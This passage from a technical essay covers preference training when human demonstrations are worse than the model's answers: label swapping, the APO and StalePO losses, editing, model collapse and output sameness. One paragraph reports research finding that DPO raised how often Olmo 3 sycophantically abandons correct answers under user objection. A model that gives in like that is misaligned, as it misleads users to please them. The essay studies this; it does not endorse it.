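Spending the extra $3,000 on targeted human labels can make the labels much more accurate. On the chatbot conversations, RLTHF raised label accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with 6% human labels. If those rates held for a set with 30% wrong labels, swapping pairs on GPT-4o's verdict would leave 25% wrong, while RLTHF would leave about 10%. Labeling every pair by hand could leave more errors than RLTHF. If people judge about as accurately as the labelers of Reddit summaries probably did, one quick verdict per pair would leave 16% wrong.

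Dropping pairs also costs money when people review them. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, began with about 150,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored two answers to each prompt from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped pairs whose scores were equal or very different. People then reviewed the remaining 54,000 pairs and approved 30,000. A 65-billion-parameter reward model scored 71.4% when trained on the 30,000 approved pairs and 70.4% when trained on all 54,000. At $0.50 per review, each approved pair would have cost $0.90 in human labor.

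Hu and colleagues dropped the pairs with the largest score gaps because a reward model can already order them. It would be a mistake to drop such pairs when the human demonstration is labeled as better than the model's answer. If the demonstration scores 1 and the model's answer 5, that label is almost certainly wrong, and the pair is one of the safest to reverse.

Demonstrations often cost far more than judging. In the news-summary study, freelancers received $4 per summary. At that price, a developer who needs 100,000 pairs and expects to drop 38% must buy about 61,000 extra demonstrations, for roughly $245,000. Swapping the labels instead of dropping the pairs requires no extra demonstrations, so a developer short of human text has good reason to pay for a judge accurate enough to swap them.

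## Training objectives for demonstrations that are worse than the model

Dropping a stale preference or reversing its label discards the few things the human answer still does better than the model's. Some training losses can teach the model these strengths without lowering its answers to the quality of the human text, but they need a rejected response that is worse than the human one, so they don't help when the rejected response is the current model's own better answer. Asking people to edit the model's answers instead of writing their own avoids much of the problem.

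### Better in a few respects, worse in the rest

In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues at Amazon define stale preferences by comparing translations one aspect at a time. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the list of aspects, $Q_k(x,y)$ the quality of translation $y$ on aspect $k$, and $y_b$ the current model's own translation. A dataset is stale for that model if, in a substantial share of its pairs, the chosen response beats $y_b$ on a small set of aspects $\mathcal{S}$ and loses on all the others:

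$$Q_k(x,y_c) > Q_k(x,y_b) \;\text{ for } k \in \mathcal{S}, \qquad Q_k(x,y_c) < Q_k(x,y_b) \;\text{ for } k \in \mathcal{K} \setminus \mathcal{S}$$

The paper uses seven aspects: legality, markup, terminology, local conventions such as units, company style, accuracy and fluency.

Old corrections end up worse than a new model's translations because editors fix the old system's translation instead of starting again, and so keep much of its wording. Across about 24,000 Hindi segments, the editor's text was closer to the old system's translation in 55.3% of cases and closer to the new model's in 23.7%.

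### Two losses that control the direction of change

In the example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, a model that usually scores 9 out of 10 trains on chosen responses that score 8 and rejected ones that score 6. DPO can lower its loss on such pairs by making the 8s either more or less likely, and making them more likely would hurt the model.

Their alternative, *anchored preference optimization* (APO), adds a preference about the direction. One version, APO-zero, raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one:

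$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The other, APO-down, tends to lower both, and the rejected one further:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big) - \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The table applies the three losses to made-up implicit rewards. Lower is better, and only comparisons within a column mean anything.

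| Outcome | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| Both rise | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| Both fall | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.35 |

DPO gives the last three outcomes the same loss. APO-down favors the outcome where both responses become less likely, which suits a model that already writes better than either. APO-zero suits a model that can improve by copying the chosen response.

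### The test on Llama

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of preference pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first set, other models wrote both responses, and about 80% of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama. In the second, Llama wrote both responses and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one. In the third, Llama wrote the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo revised it to produce the chosen one. In the fourth, Llama again wrote the rejected response, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen one from scratch.

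They tested the model after each of 18 passes over the data on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before training. The table shows the change in points at the best checkpoint, with the average over all 18 in parentheses.

| Chosen responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from weaker models | 1.1 (−0.7) | 0.8 (−2.0) | 2.7 (0.6) |
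| Llama's better sample | 4.0 (0.6) | 4.7 (0.0) | 3.7 (1.6) |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | 0.6 (−1.7) | 7.7 (2.9) | −1.1 (−5.2) |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | −5.0 (−6.9) | −1.7 (−2.7) | −6.5 (−12.5) |

The top row weakly supports the argument about 8s and 6s. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their scores on the test itself favors lucky results, and on a later version of the test APO-down's lead over DPO shrank, with 4.8 points against 4.3. In the third row, where the chosen responses were real improvements, using a loss that lowered their probability made the model worse.

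The bottom row is harder to explain. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were much better than Llama's, so APO-zero should have helped, but it didn't. Too much training can't fully explain this, because DPO had already lost at least five points after the first pass. Plain SFT on the same chosen responses gained 2.5 points at its best. On the later version of the test, APO-down gained 1.7 points with these pairs while APO-zero lost 4.9, the opposite of what the argument implies.

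D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame the many irrelevant differences between two texts written separately, any of which a contrastive loss can exploit. Human-over-model pairs have the same problem, so even a developer whose demonstrators clearly beat the model may do better with SFT than with such pairs.

Real datasets mix good and bad demonstrations. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with a reward model and using the scores to choose the loss for that pair.

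### StalePO

APO-down makes both responses less likely without controlling what replaces them. The lost probability could go to the model's usual good answers or to something worse. Dhaipule and colleagues therefore add two restraints. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StalePO}} = \sigma\big(\tilde r(y_c)\big) - \sigma\big(\tilde r(y_c) - \tilde r(y_r)\big) + \lambda \max\!\Big(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\Big)$$

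with an adjusted implicit reward

$$\tilde r(y) = \beta \Big( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j})\big) \Big)$$

It has three parts:

- **Downward pressure.** The first two terms are APO-down.
- **An anchor.** The term with $\lambda$ penalizes the model if its own original translation $y_b$ becomes less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, halving that probability costs 0.69, and raising it costs nothing.
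- **A token-level penalty.** The sum compares the full list of next-token probabilities with the reference policy's at every position. A response can keep the same total probability while the model becomes far too sure of some words and too unsure of others, and this term catches that.

The model was GPT-OSS, with 120 billion parameters. Each training example contained an old system's translation as the rejected response, a human's correction as the chosen response, and GPT-OSS's own translation as the anchor. For Hindi, Dhaipule and colleagues kept 24,000 corrections that modernized the style or fixed punctuation. For Turkish, they used 10,000 corrections without filtering them.

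Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each translated segment on the seven aspects. The table gives the change in pass rates for Hindi, in percentage points.

| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | Passes all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the corrections | 2.0 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Downward pressure only | 2.3 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| DPO with anchor | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
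| DPO with token-level penalty | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Downward pressure and anchor | 15.4 | 16.9 | −6.4 | 7.4 |
| StalePO, all three parts | 20.9 | 16.5 | −5.4 | 14.9 |

Dhaipule and colleagues say all three parts are necessary, but in their table, downward pressure and the anchor produce half of the gain without the third part. They trained each version only once, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.

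Professional translators reviewed 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a similar improvement, with the share passing every check rising by 13.8 points. They found a 37.3-point gain in fluency, much larger than the gain Claude found. Amazon doesn't disclose the pass rates themselves, so it's unclear whether most segments or only a few passed before training.

Accuracy fell by 5.4 points in Claude's ratings and 3.5 in the translators', mostly because the model left short stretches untranslated. In its style guide, the company asks for everyday English loanwords in Hindi script, such as the word for "enter," and the model may have followed this instruction too broadly. Geng and colleagues saw a similar overshoot in their experiment with headings.

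The share of Turkish segments that passed all seven checks rose by 4.6 percentage points, while DPO again changed almost nothing. No translators checked the Turkish results. The smaller gain isn't surprising, because GPT-OSS started with fewer style problems in Turkish and the unselected corrections didn't concentrate on any one weakness.

Similarity to the human corrections was a poor measure of quality here. SFT raised BLEU, which measures word overlap with them, from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4, so a developer who relied on BLEU would have picked SFT.

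### When the rejected response is the model's own better answer

In the StalePO experiments, an older system wrote every rejected translation, so the chosen translation in each pair was the better one. In a human-over-model pair, the rejected response is the current model's own answer. If that answer is better than the human's, APO-down pushes the model away from it. At the start of training, APO-down lowers the probability of only the rejected response. It increasingly lowers the chosen response's probability too after a gap opens between them.

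The model in the earlier example gives a good answer 60% of the time, the demonstrator's weaker answer 5% of the time and other answers 35% of the time. If training lowers the good answer's score by 0.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the good answer falls to 48%, the demonstrator's answer rises to 6.5% and the others rise to 46%. The model now gives its best answer less often without having learned to copy the demonstrator, and most of the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody has judged.

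StalePO's anchor would prevent this if the rejected response and the anchor were the same text. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the anchor resists a drop in that response's probability at least 40 times as strongly as the preference terms push for one. The rejected response's implicit reward then stays at zero, and the preference terms become $\sigma(\tilde r(y_c)) - \sigma(\tilde r(y_c))$, which is zero whatever happens to the chosen response. The pair does no harm, but the model also learns nothing about the style guide from it. If the rejected response is a different sample from the anchor, the anchor only partly protects it.

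Neither paper tested pairs like these, but Dhaipule and colleagues say that their method doesn't help when the model is already better on every aspect, and that it's the wrong choice when the human text is better on all of them.

The effect of training a model to reject an answer seems to depend on who wrote that answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained an eight-billion-parameter model to prefer wrong solutions to right ones, both written by a model half its size. Accuracy on math still rose slightly, from about 71.1% to at least 71.9%. The wrong solutions may have been better in ways other than the final answer, but the result also fits the idea that training a model to reject good answers it didn't write is fairly harmless.

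### Putting an older model's answer in the pair

A developer with mediocre demonstrations could copy the structure of Amazon's data. The demonstration remains the chosen response, an older and weaker model writes the rejected one, and the current model's answer serves as the anchor. The preference label is then usually right, and the model can learn from whatever the person did better than the older model.

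Geng and colleagues found that such a contrast can help where imitation hurts. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports another example, in which a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. SFT on answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered this average to 64.5, while DPO that preferred those answers to a much smaller Qwen model's raised it to 72.9. However, the larger Qwen model itself scored 83.2, so this isn't a clean case of learning from weaker text.

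Results elsewhere are mixed. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training a stronger model on one set of pairs from two weaker models lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. *CroCo* (2026) compared pairs of a model's own samples with pairs written by another model. Training on the other model's pairs raised scores by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all.

A more specific danger comes from always taking the chosen response from one source and the rejected response from another. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature of the text, such as bullet points, predicts the label. If a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones have the feature, a guess based on it alone is right with probability

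$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose 20% of human answers and 70% of the older model's answers contain bullet points. A model could then predict 75% of the labels correctly from bullet points rather than quality, and more data from the same sources wouldn't help. In Curci's experiments, a small Olmo model gained 4.8 points on average from judged pairs drawn from many models, and lost 0.14 from pairs drawn from two. Even without a judge, drawing pairs from more models recovered part of the gap for most of the models tested.

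Using several older models for the rejected responses would therefore help somewhat, but it wouldn't hide features that distinguish human writing from the output of all those models. Hiding those features requires some pairs in which the chosen response is a model's answer, which brings back the need for a judge.

A model can also pick up features that no single pair reveals. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the training pairs contained no clear examples of this behavior. The Qwen model that wrote many of the chosen responses gives in far more often than the model that wrote the rejected ones. Training only on pairs from those two models gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the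 labels on those pairs gave 0.6%.

APO-zero and APO-down passed on the habit at least as strongly as DPO, while SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase. The anchored losses control whether a response becomes more or less likely, but not which differences the model learns. This could even be useful with human demonstrations, if people give in less readily than the older model does.

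### Editing the model's answer

Someone who edits a model's answer sees it first and can keep the good parts, unlike someone who writes a demonstration. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators ranked two answers and then improved the better one, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited version on top. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) reports that annotators at Baichuan, a Chinese company, changed the best answer only when it fell short of a set standard, which saves work and avoids needless changes to good answers.

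Common practice is weak evidence that editing helps. The Llama test is a more direct comparison because GPT-4 Turbo supplied the chosen responses in the last two rows. With APO-zero, training on its revisions raised the score by up to 7.7 points, while training on answers it wrote from scratch lowered the score by at least 1.7. But the editor was a stronger model, and human editors may change more than they need to.

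An edit also shows the model more precisely what was wrong. Suppose a model summarizes the unemployment passage and gives the earlier figure for jobless claims as 860,000, and an editor corrects it to 866,000. Everything before the number is identical in both versions and cancels in the DPO loss, so training on the pair can't teach the model to be briefer or to copy the editor's phrasing. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) have the model do the rewriting instead. People mark the passages they like and dislike and say why, the model rewrites the disliked ones one at a time, and each step gives a preference pair. This worked better than ranking two answers or rewriting the whole answer.

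Whether to imitate the edited text as well depends on how good it is. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), a study of machine translation, SFT on human corrections followed by a preference loss gave the best results. In Amazon's Hindi data, SFT on the corrections barely helped, probably because GPT-OSS's own translations were already better than the corrected ones. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) warns that imitating edits can be suboptimal, and notes that the same edits can serve as preferences for the edited text over the original.

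Edited answers become outdated as the model improves. Meta used all its preference data to train reward models but only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because training a reward model only requires the answers to be ranked correctly, whereas DPO may also make the model's answers more like the chosen ones.

Some edits make an answer worse, too. *HelpSteer3* (2025) found enough bad human edits to build training pairs that contrast them with good ones. It also trained an editing model, which often returned the original answer unchanged, perhaps because human editors keep most of the words and copying them already gives a low SFT loss. Although this is a fault in a model that should be fixing mistakes, human editors need to be allowed to leave an answer unchanged. An editor who has to change an answer they can't improve will probably make it worse, and the better text will again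 be the rejected one in the pair.

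## Keeping human demonstrations to prevent collapse and sameness

A demonstration that is worse than the model's answer can still contain something the model rarely writes. Without such text, a model that learns from its own outputs may lose uncommon answers and give much the same response every time. Keeping some human data slows this loss. But no study described here shows that weak demonstrations protect variety better than good ones. The need for variety also doesn't justify labeling weak demonstrations as better than the model's answers.

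### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines *model collapse* as a decline over generations of models, each trained on data that earlier ones generated. The rare parts of the original distribution disappear first. Later, the outputs vary little and barely resemble the original data.

The main cause of collapse is sampling. An answer that people give once in 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, and the next model can't learn an answer that isn't in its data. Limits on what a model can represent and flaws in its training add errors.

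Suppose some feature of human answers, such as how formal they are, follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The first model estimates the mean and variance from 20 human answers, then generates 20 answers of its own. The second model estimates both from those 20, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. On average it comes to 19/20 of the true variance, so the expected variance falls by 5% a generation:

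$$\mathbb{E}[v_t] = 0.95^t$$

Half of the variance is gone after about 14 generations. Dividing by 19 instead of 20 removes the bias in the estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. The average variance over many runs stays at 1 only because a few runs in which it grows offset the many in which it shrinks.

Now suppose that people write 4 of the 20 answers in each generation. Ignoring drift in the mean, the expected variance follows

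$$v_{t+1} = 0.95\,(0.8\,v_t + 0.2)$$

and settles at 0.19/0.24, or about 0.79. (Allowing for drift raises this to about 0.88, because the human and model answers then center on different points and the mixture is wider.) The table compares this with two other ways of using the data.

| Data for each new model | Variance after 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 answers from the latest model | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
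| 16 from the latest model, 4 from people | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| All earlier data, plus 20 answers from the latest model | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Twenty samples is very few. With 1,000, the variance is expected to shrink by 0.1% a generation and takes about 700 generations to halve. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also find that collapse is slow for simple distributions when there are many samples. Language has far more rare cases than a normal distribution, so some of those cases could vanish much sooner.

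Shumailov and colleagues tested a small language model (125 million parameters) on Wikipedia text. Each generation trained on text produced by the one before, and predictions of real text got worse over the generations. They got only slightly worse when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. But those runs made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the difference may not be due only to the original data.

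### Adding new data without discarding the old

Developers rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the approach in the table's last row by training small language models on short stories. The loss on test stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them. Adding stories also made the dataset larger, but models trained on an equally large set written only by the small models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not humans wrote it.

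Accumulation preserved less variety in images. Models that generated faces still varied them in broad ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories.

*Position* (2025), a paper on conflicting accounts of model collapse, points out that the human share of an accumulating dataset shrinks towards zero. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that collapse generally persists unless the *synthetic* share shrinks to zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* defines it by comparing training on a mixture with training on the same amount of real data. A variance that settles at 0.79 is therefore a partial collapse by the definition in *Strong Model Collapse*, but not a collapse by Gerstgrasser's.

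### How much human data is enough

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that when each generation has equal amounts of human and model data, the best weight on the human data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same best weight for one type of regression, and a best weight of at least one half in all the settings it studies.

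Estimating an average shows where the number comes from. In each generation, the new estimate combines the average of some fresh human samples, with weight $w$, and the average of as many samples from the previous model. If sampling alone gives each average an error variance of $s$, the estimate's long-run error variance $V$ satisfies

$$V = w^2 s + (1-w)^2 (V + s)$$

Using human data alone gives $V = s$. A weight of 0.62 on human data gives $0.62s$, the lowest possible value, and a weight of 0.2 gives $1.9s$. The model's samples help because they carry information from earlier human samples, but weighting them too heavily lets errors build up.

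These results treat the human data as the truth, so when a model writes better than its demonstrators, its improvements count as errors. The best weight for staying close to human text is therefore not the best weight for writing well.

Sampling temperature matters too. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study a dataset that grows by $\mu$ human answers for every model answer. The share of each answer, $\theta$, changes over time according to

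$$\dot\theta = \tau(\theta) - \theta + \mu(\theta_0 - \theta) + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta_0$ is the human share, $\tau(\theta)$ the share in the model's samples and $\varepsilon$ the training error. At temperature 1, $\tau(\theta)$ equals $\theta$, and human data gradually restores the original shares. At lower temperatures, the model overproduces common answers. Suppose 70% of people give one answer and 30% another, and the model samples at temperature 0.5 with no training error. The rarer answer settles at 17% if half of the new data is human, and at 6% if a fifth is.

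Marchi and colleagues also prove that a high enough ratio of human to model examples keeps the model close to a stable mix of answers. Their guarantee requires far more human data than earlier work implied, and the amount grows with the number $n$ of possible answers. They suggest, for example, a ratio that grows slightly faster than $n^{2.5}$. Ignoring constants, that is more than 30 million human examples per model example when there are 1,000 possible answers. No developer could supply this much, but a typical model may need far less than the worst case requires.

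Experiments suggest that a modest amount of human data can be enough. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced human training examples for fact-checking and question answering with examples from models such as GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% usually reduced performance only slightly, while replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. Training on 5,000 examples worked better when just 125 of them were human than when all were synthetic. The benefit of human examples doesn't seem to come from greater variety, because the synthetic examples in the fact-checking datasets contained fewer duplicates and still worked less well.

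Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran chains of 20 generations on social media posts and Wikipedia. With one collection of tweets, quality and variety barely changed when a sixteenth of the new data was synthetic. They fell more at an eighth and a quarter, and leveled off at about half. Some other datasets lost little at any share, so there is no single safe percentage. Human data mainly influenced outputs of the same kind, so a developer who keeps human emails should not expect them to preserve variety in stories.

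### Selecting the model's outputs

Another way to prevent model collapse is to check the model's outputs and train only on those that pass. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained a model on arithmetic problems that another model had solved. The new model did worse than the one that wrote the solutions when it trained on ten million of them unchecked, but better when a good enough verifier selected them. The turning point was a verifier score of around 0.6, on a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and a perfect verifier scores 1.

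In the long run, the gains depend on the verifier. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove for linear regression that repeated filtering first brings a model closer to the truth and then pulls it towards the verifier's own estimate. They also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), performance on math problems improved and then declined when a reward model filtered the data and the amount of data stayed constant. Increasing the amount each round delayed or prevented the decline.

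Filtering can maintain quality and still reduce variety. Suppose a judge keeps the better half of a model's answers, and formality correlates with the judge's score at 0.5. If both are normally distributed, the variance in formality falls by 16% in one round, three times the loss from refitting to 20 samples. Yi and colleagues cite a proof that repeatedly selecting answers by reward leaves only the highest-scoring ones.

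A verifier can therefore replace human demonstrations as a source of quality, but not necessarily of variety. If it also favors machine-written text, as many language-model judges do, it will filter out the human phrasing the demonstrations could have contributed.

### Sameness within and across models

A model's answers can become too similar even if the model isn't repeatedly trained on its own outputs. This narrowing of content or style, called *homogenization*, can occur within one model or make different models resemble each other.

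*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers at temperature 1 from each of 20 models for 1,100 prompts that allow many good responses. It counted the distinct answers using a classifier that agreed with human labels 79% of the time. Two answers were distinct if a user would benefit from seeing both. A second score, out of 10, combines novelty with quality.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Novelty and quality |
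|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but scored low on a measure that included quality, so variety alone is a poor goal. Newer models may behave differently.

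Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers varied more than eight samples from any one of three leading models did. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the researchers named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers printed in the paper. But this compares eight people with one model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one person asked eight times would probably repeat the same car. The comparison is most relevant when millions of people consult the same model.

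Different models also produce similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings score close to 1. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

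Part of this similarity comes from answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas were clearly different. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, compared with about 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. The models' answers are therefore unusually similar, but less so than the raw scores suggest.

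Neither study has a matched sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The lack of a human sample matters for their main example, metaphors about time, in which 15 newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of answers. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit rather than narrowing the range of answers.

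### How training reduces variety

Preference training can turn a reward model's slight preference into answers that are nearly all alike. Suppose a river metaphor and a thief metaphor start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the river 0.5 higher. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes the river $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the thief.

Preference training isn't the only cause of sameness. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of answers on 15 tasks after each stage of training seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The table gives the change in the average distance between a model's answers, as a percentage of the distance in the pretrained model.

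| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety during SFT on worked solutions from only two models. Instruct's SFT started from that narrowed model and used answers from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The breadth of the data therefore seems to matter as well as the training method. Models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the comparison doesn't show whether human answers would have done better.

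Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, just 38% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on an instruction-following test. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions' stories beat the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons but were about 63% less varied. A developer would be unlikely to give up that much quality to restore the old variety, but might want to recover part of it.

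Prompts can recover some variety without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the human group's variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, which made the wording and imagery more varied. Among the answers that a labeling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

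This remedy may weaken as preference training continues. In experiments with reward models, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that models became steadily harder to steer towards other perspectives by prompting, however strong the reward was.

### Do worse demonstrations preserve variety?

The closest test used Dolly, a dataset whose human answers GPT-4 usually rated below ChatGPT's. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned two Llama models on either Dolly's human answers or model answers to the same prompts. The table scores the wording from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less repetition.

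| Source of training answers | 8 billion parameters, within an answer | 8 billion, across answers | 70 billion, within an answer | 70 billion, across answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.1 | 55.1 | 78.1 | 58.4 |
| People | 76.6 | 52.1 | 80.6 | 61.5 |
| The same Llama model | 73.1 | 53.7 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| Four models of similar size | 75.5 | 53.0 | 77.4 | 58.9 |

Training with human answers led to the most varied wording within each answer. Variety across answers is the better measure of sameness, and on that measure human answers helped the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, but ranked last for the smaller one. Answers from four very large models helped the larger model just as much, with a score of 61.7. Variety of meaning did not differ significantly. Length also complicates the results, because the human answers averaged 79 tokens and the models' 243, and short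 texts have less room for repetition.

It is unclear how much keeping human demonstrations lowers quality. Schaffelder and Gatt measured quality only on replies to harmful requests. Models trained on human answers tended to score lower there, but the scores came from a Llama model, which may be biased toward machine-written text.

Fine-tuning on human answers changed how the models judged other text. Beforehand, both models strongly preferred model-written news summaries to human ones. Afterward, the smaller model showed almost no preference, and the larger model's preference was somewhat weaker. The smaller model may have become a worse judge, since choosing at random would also remove the preference.

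Kovač and colleagues split their datasets into 800 clusters and compared how each changed over 20 generations in the chains they ran. Clusters with higher-quality human text tended to lose less variety and less quality. This correlation counts against the idea that poor text protects variety and gives no reason to prefer bad demonstrations, though it comes from short posts and encyclopedia paragraphs, with models of under two billion parameters.

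To test directly whether worse human answers help preserve variety, researchers could collect many human answers to each prompt, sort them by quality, and train one model on the better answers and another on the worse ones, with the two sets matched for length and variety. If the worse answers preserved more variety for the same loss of quality, there would be a case for keeping them as they are. Otherwise, developers should keep varied answers and correct or discard the bad ones.

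### Choosing a human-data anchor

A *human-data anchor* is human text kept in training to limit how far a model drifts. The text can serve this purpose without being labeled better than the model's answer. Human-over-model pairs require that label and are also a poor way to preserve variety.

In the earlier example with three answers, a model that fully minimizes the SFT loss still gives all three, while a model trained with an exact round of SPIN at $\lambda = 0.1$ gives the worst one almost every time. Real training stops well before either minimum, but the more a developer reuses the same pairs, the further the label can push the model past the human distribution.

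The simplest anchor is a small SFT term next to a loss on properly judged pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{judged pairs}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Cutting a demonstration's probability to a tenth adds 2.3 to its SFT loss, however rare it already was, so the SFT term helps keep uncommon answers from disappearing completely. It helps preserve common mistakes just as much, so a developer can keep $\gamma$ small and lower it if quality suffers. StalePO's anchor, by contrast, adds no human variety because it protects the model's own earlier answer.

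Mixing a fixed share of human answers into the model's own unselected samples is riskier. In the three-answer example, the model starts with an average quality of 8.2 and the demonstrators average 6.4. If each round's SFT data is 10% human and the model matches it perfectly, average quality falls to 8.0 after one round and 7.0 after ten. It keeps falling towards 6.4, so even a small human share eventually brings the model down to the demonstrators' level unless something else in training rewards better answers.

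Keeping human answers only when they win a comparison avoids that decline, but the judge may keep mostly those that resemble a model's. Checking each answer for errors instead would preserve more variety. The InstructGPT contractor's summary would fail because the 860,000 figure is wrong. Once corrected, it would pass, and the training data would still include an example of a person's plain, brief style, even if a judge preferred a longer answer.

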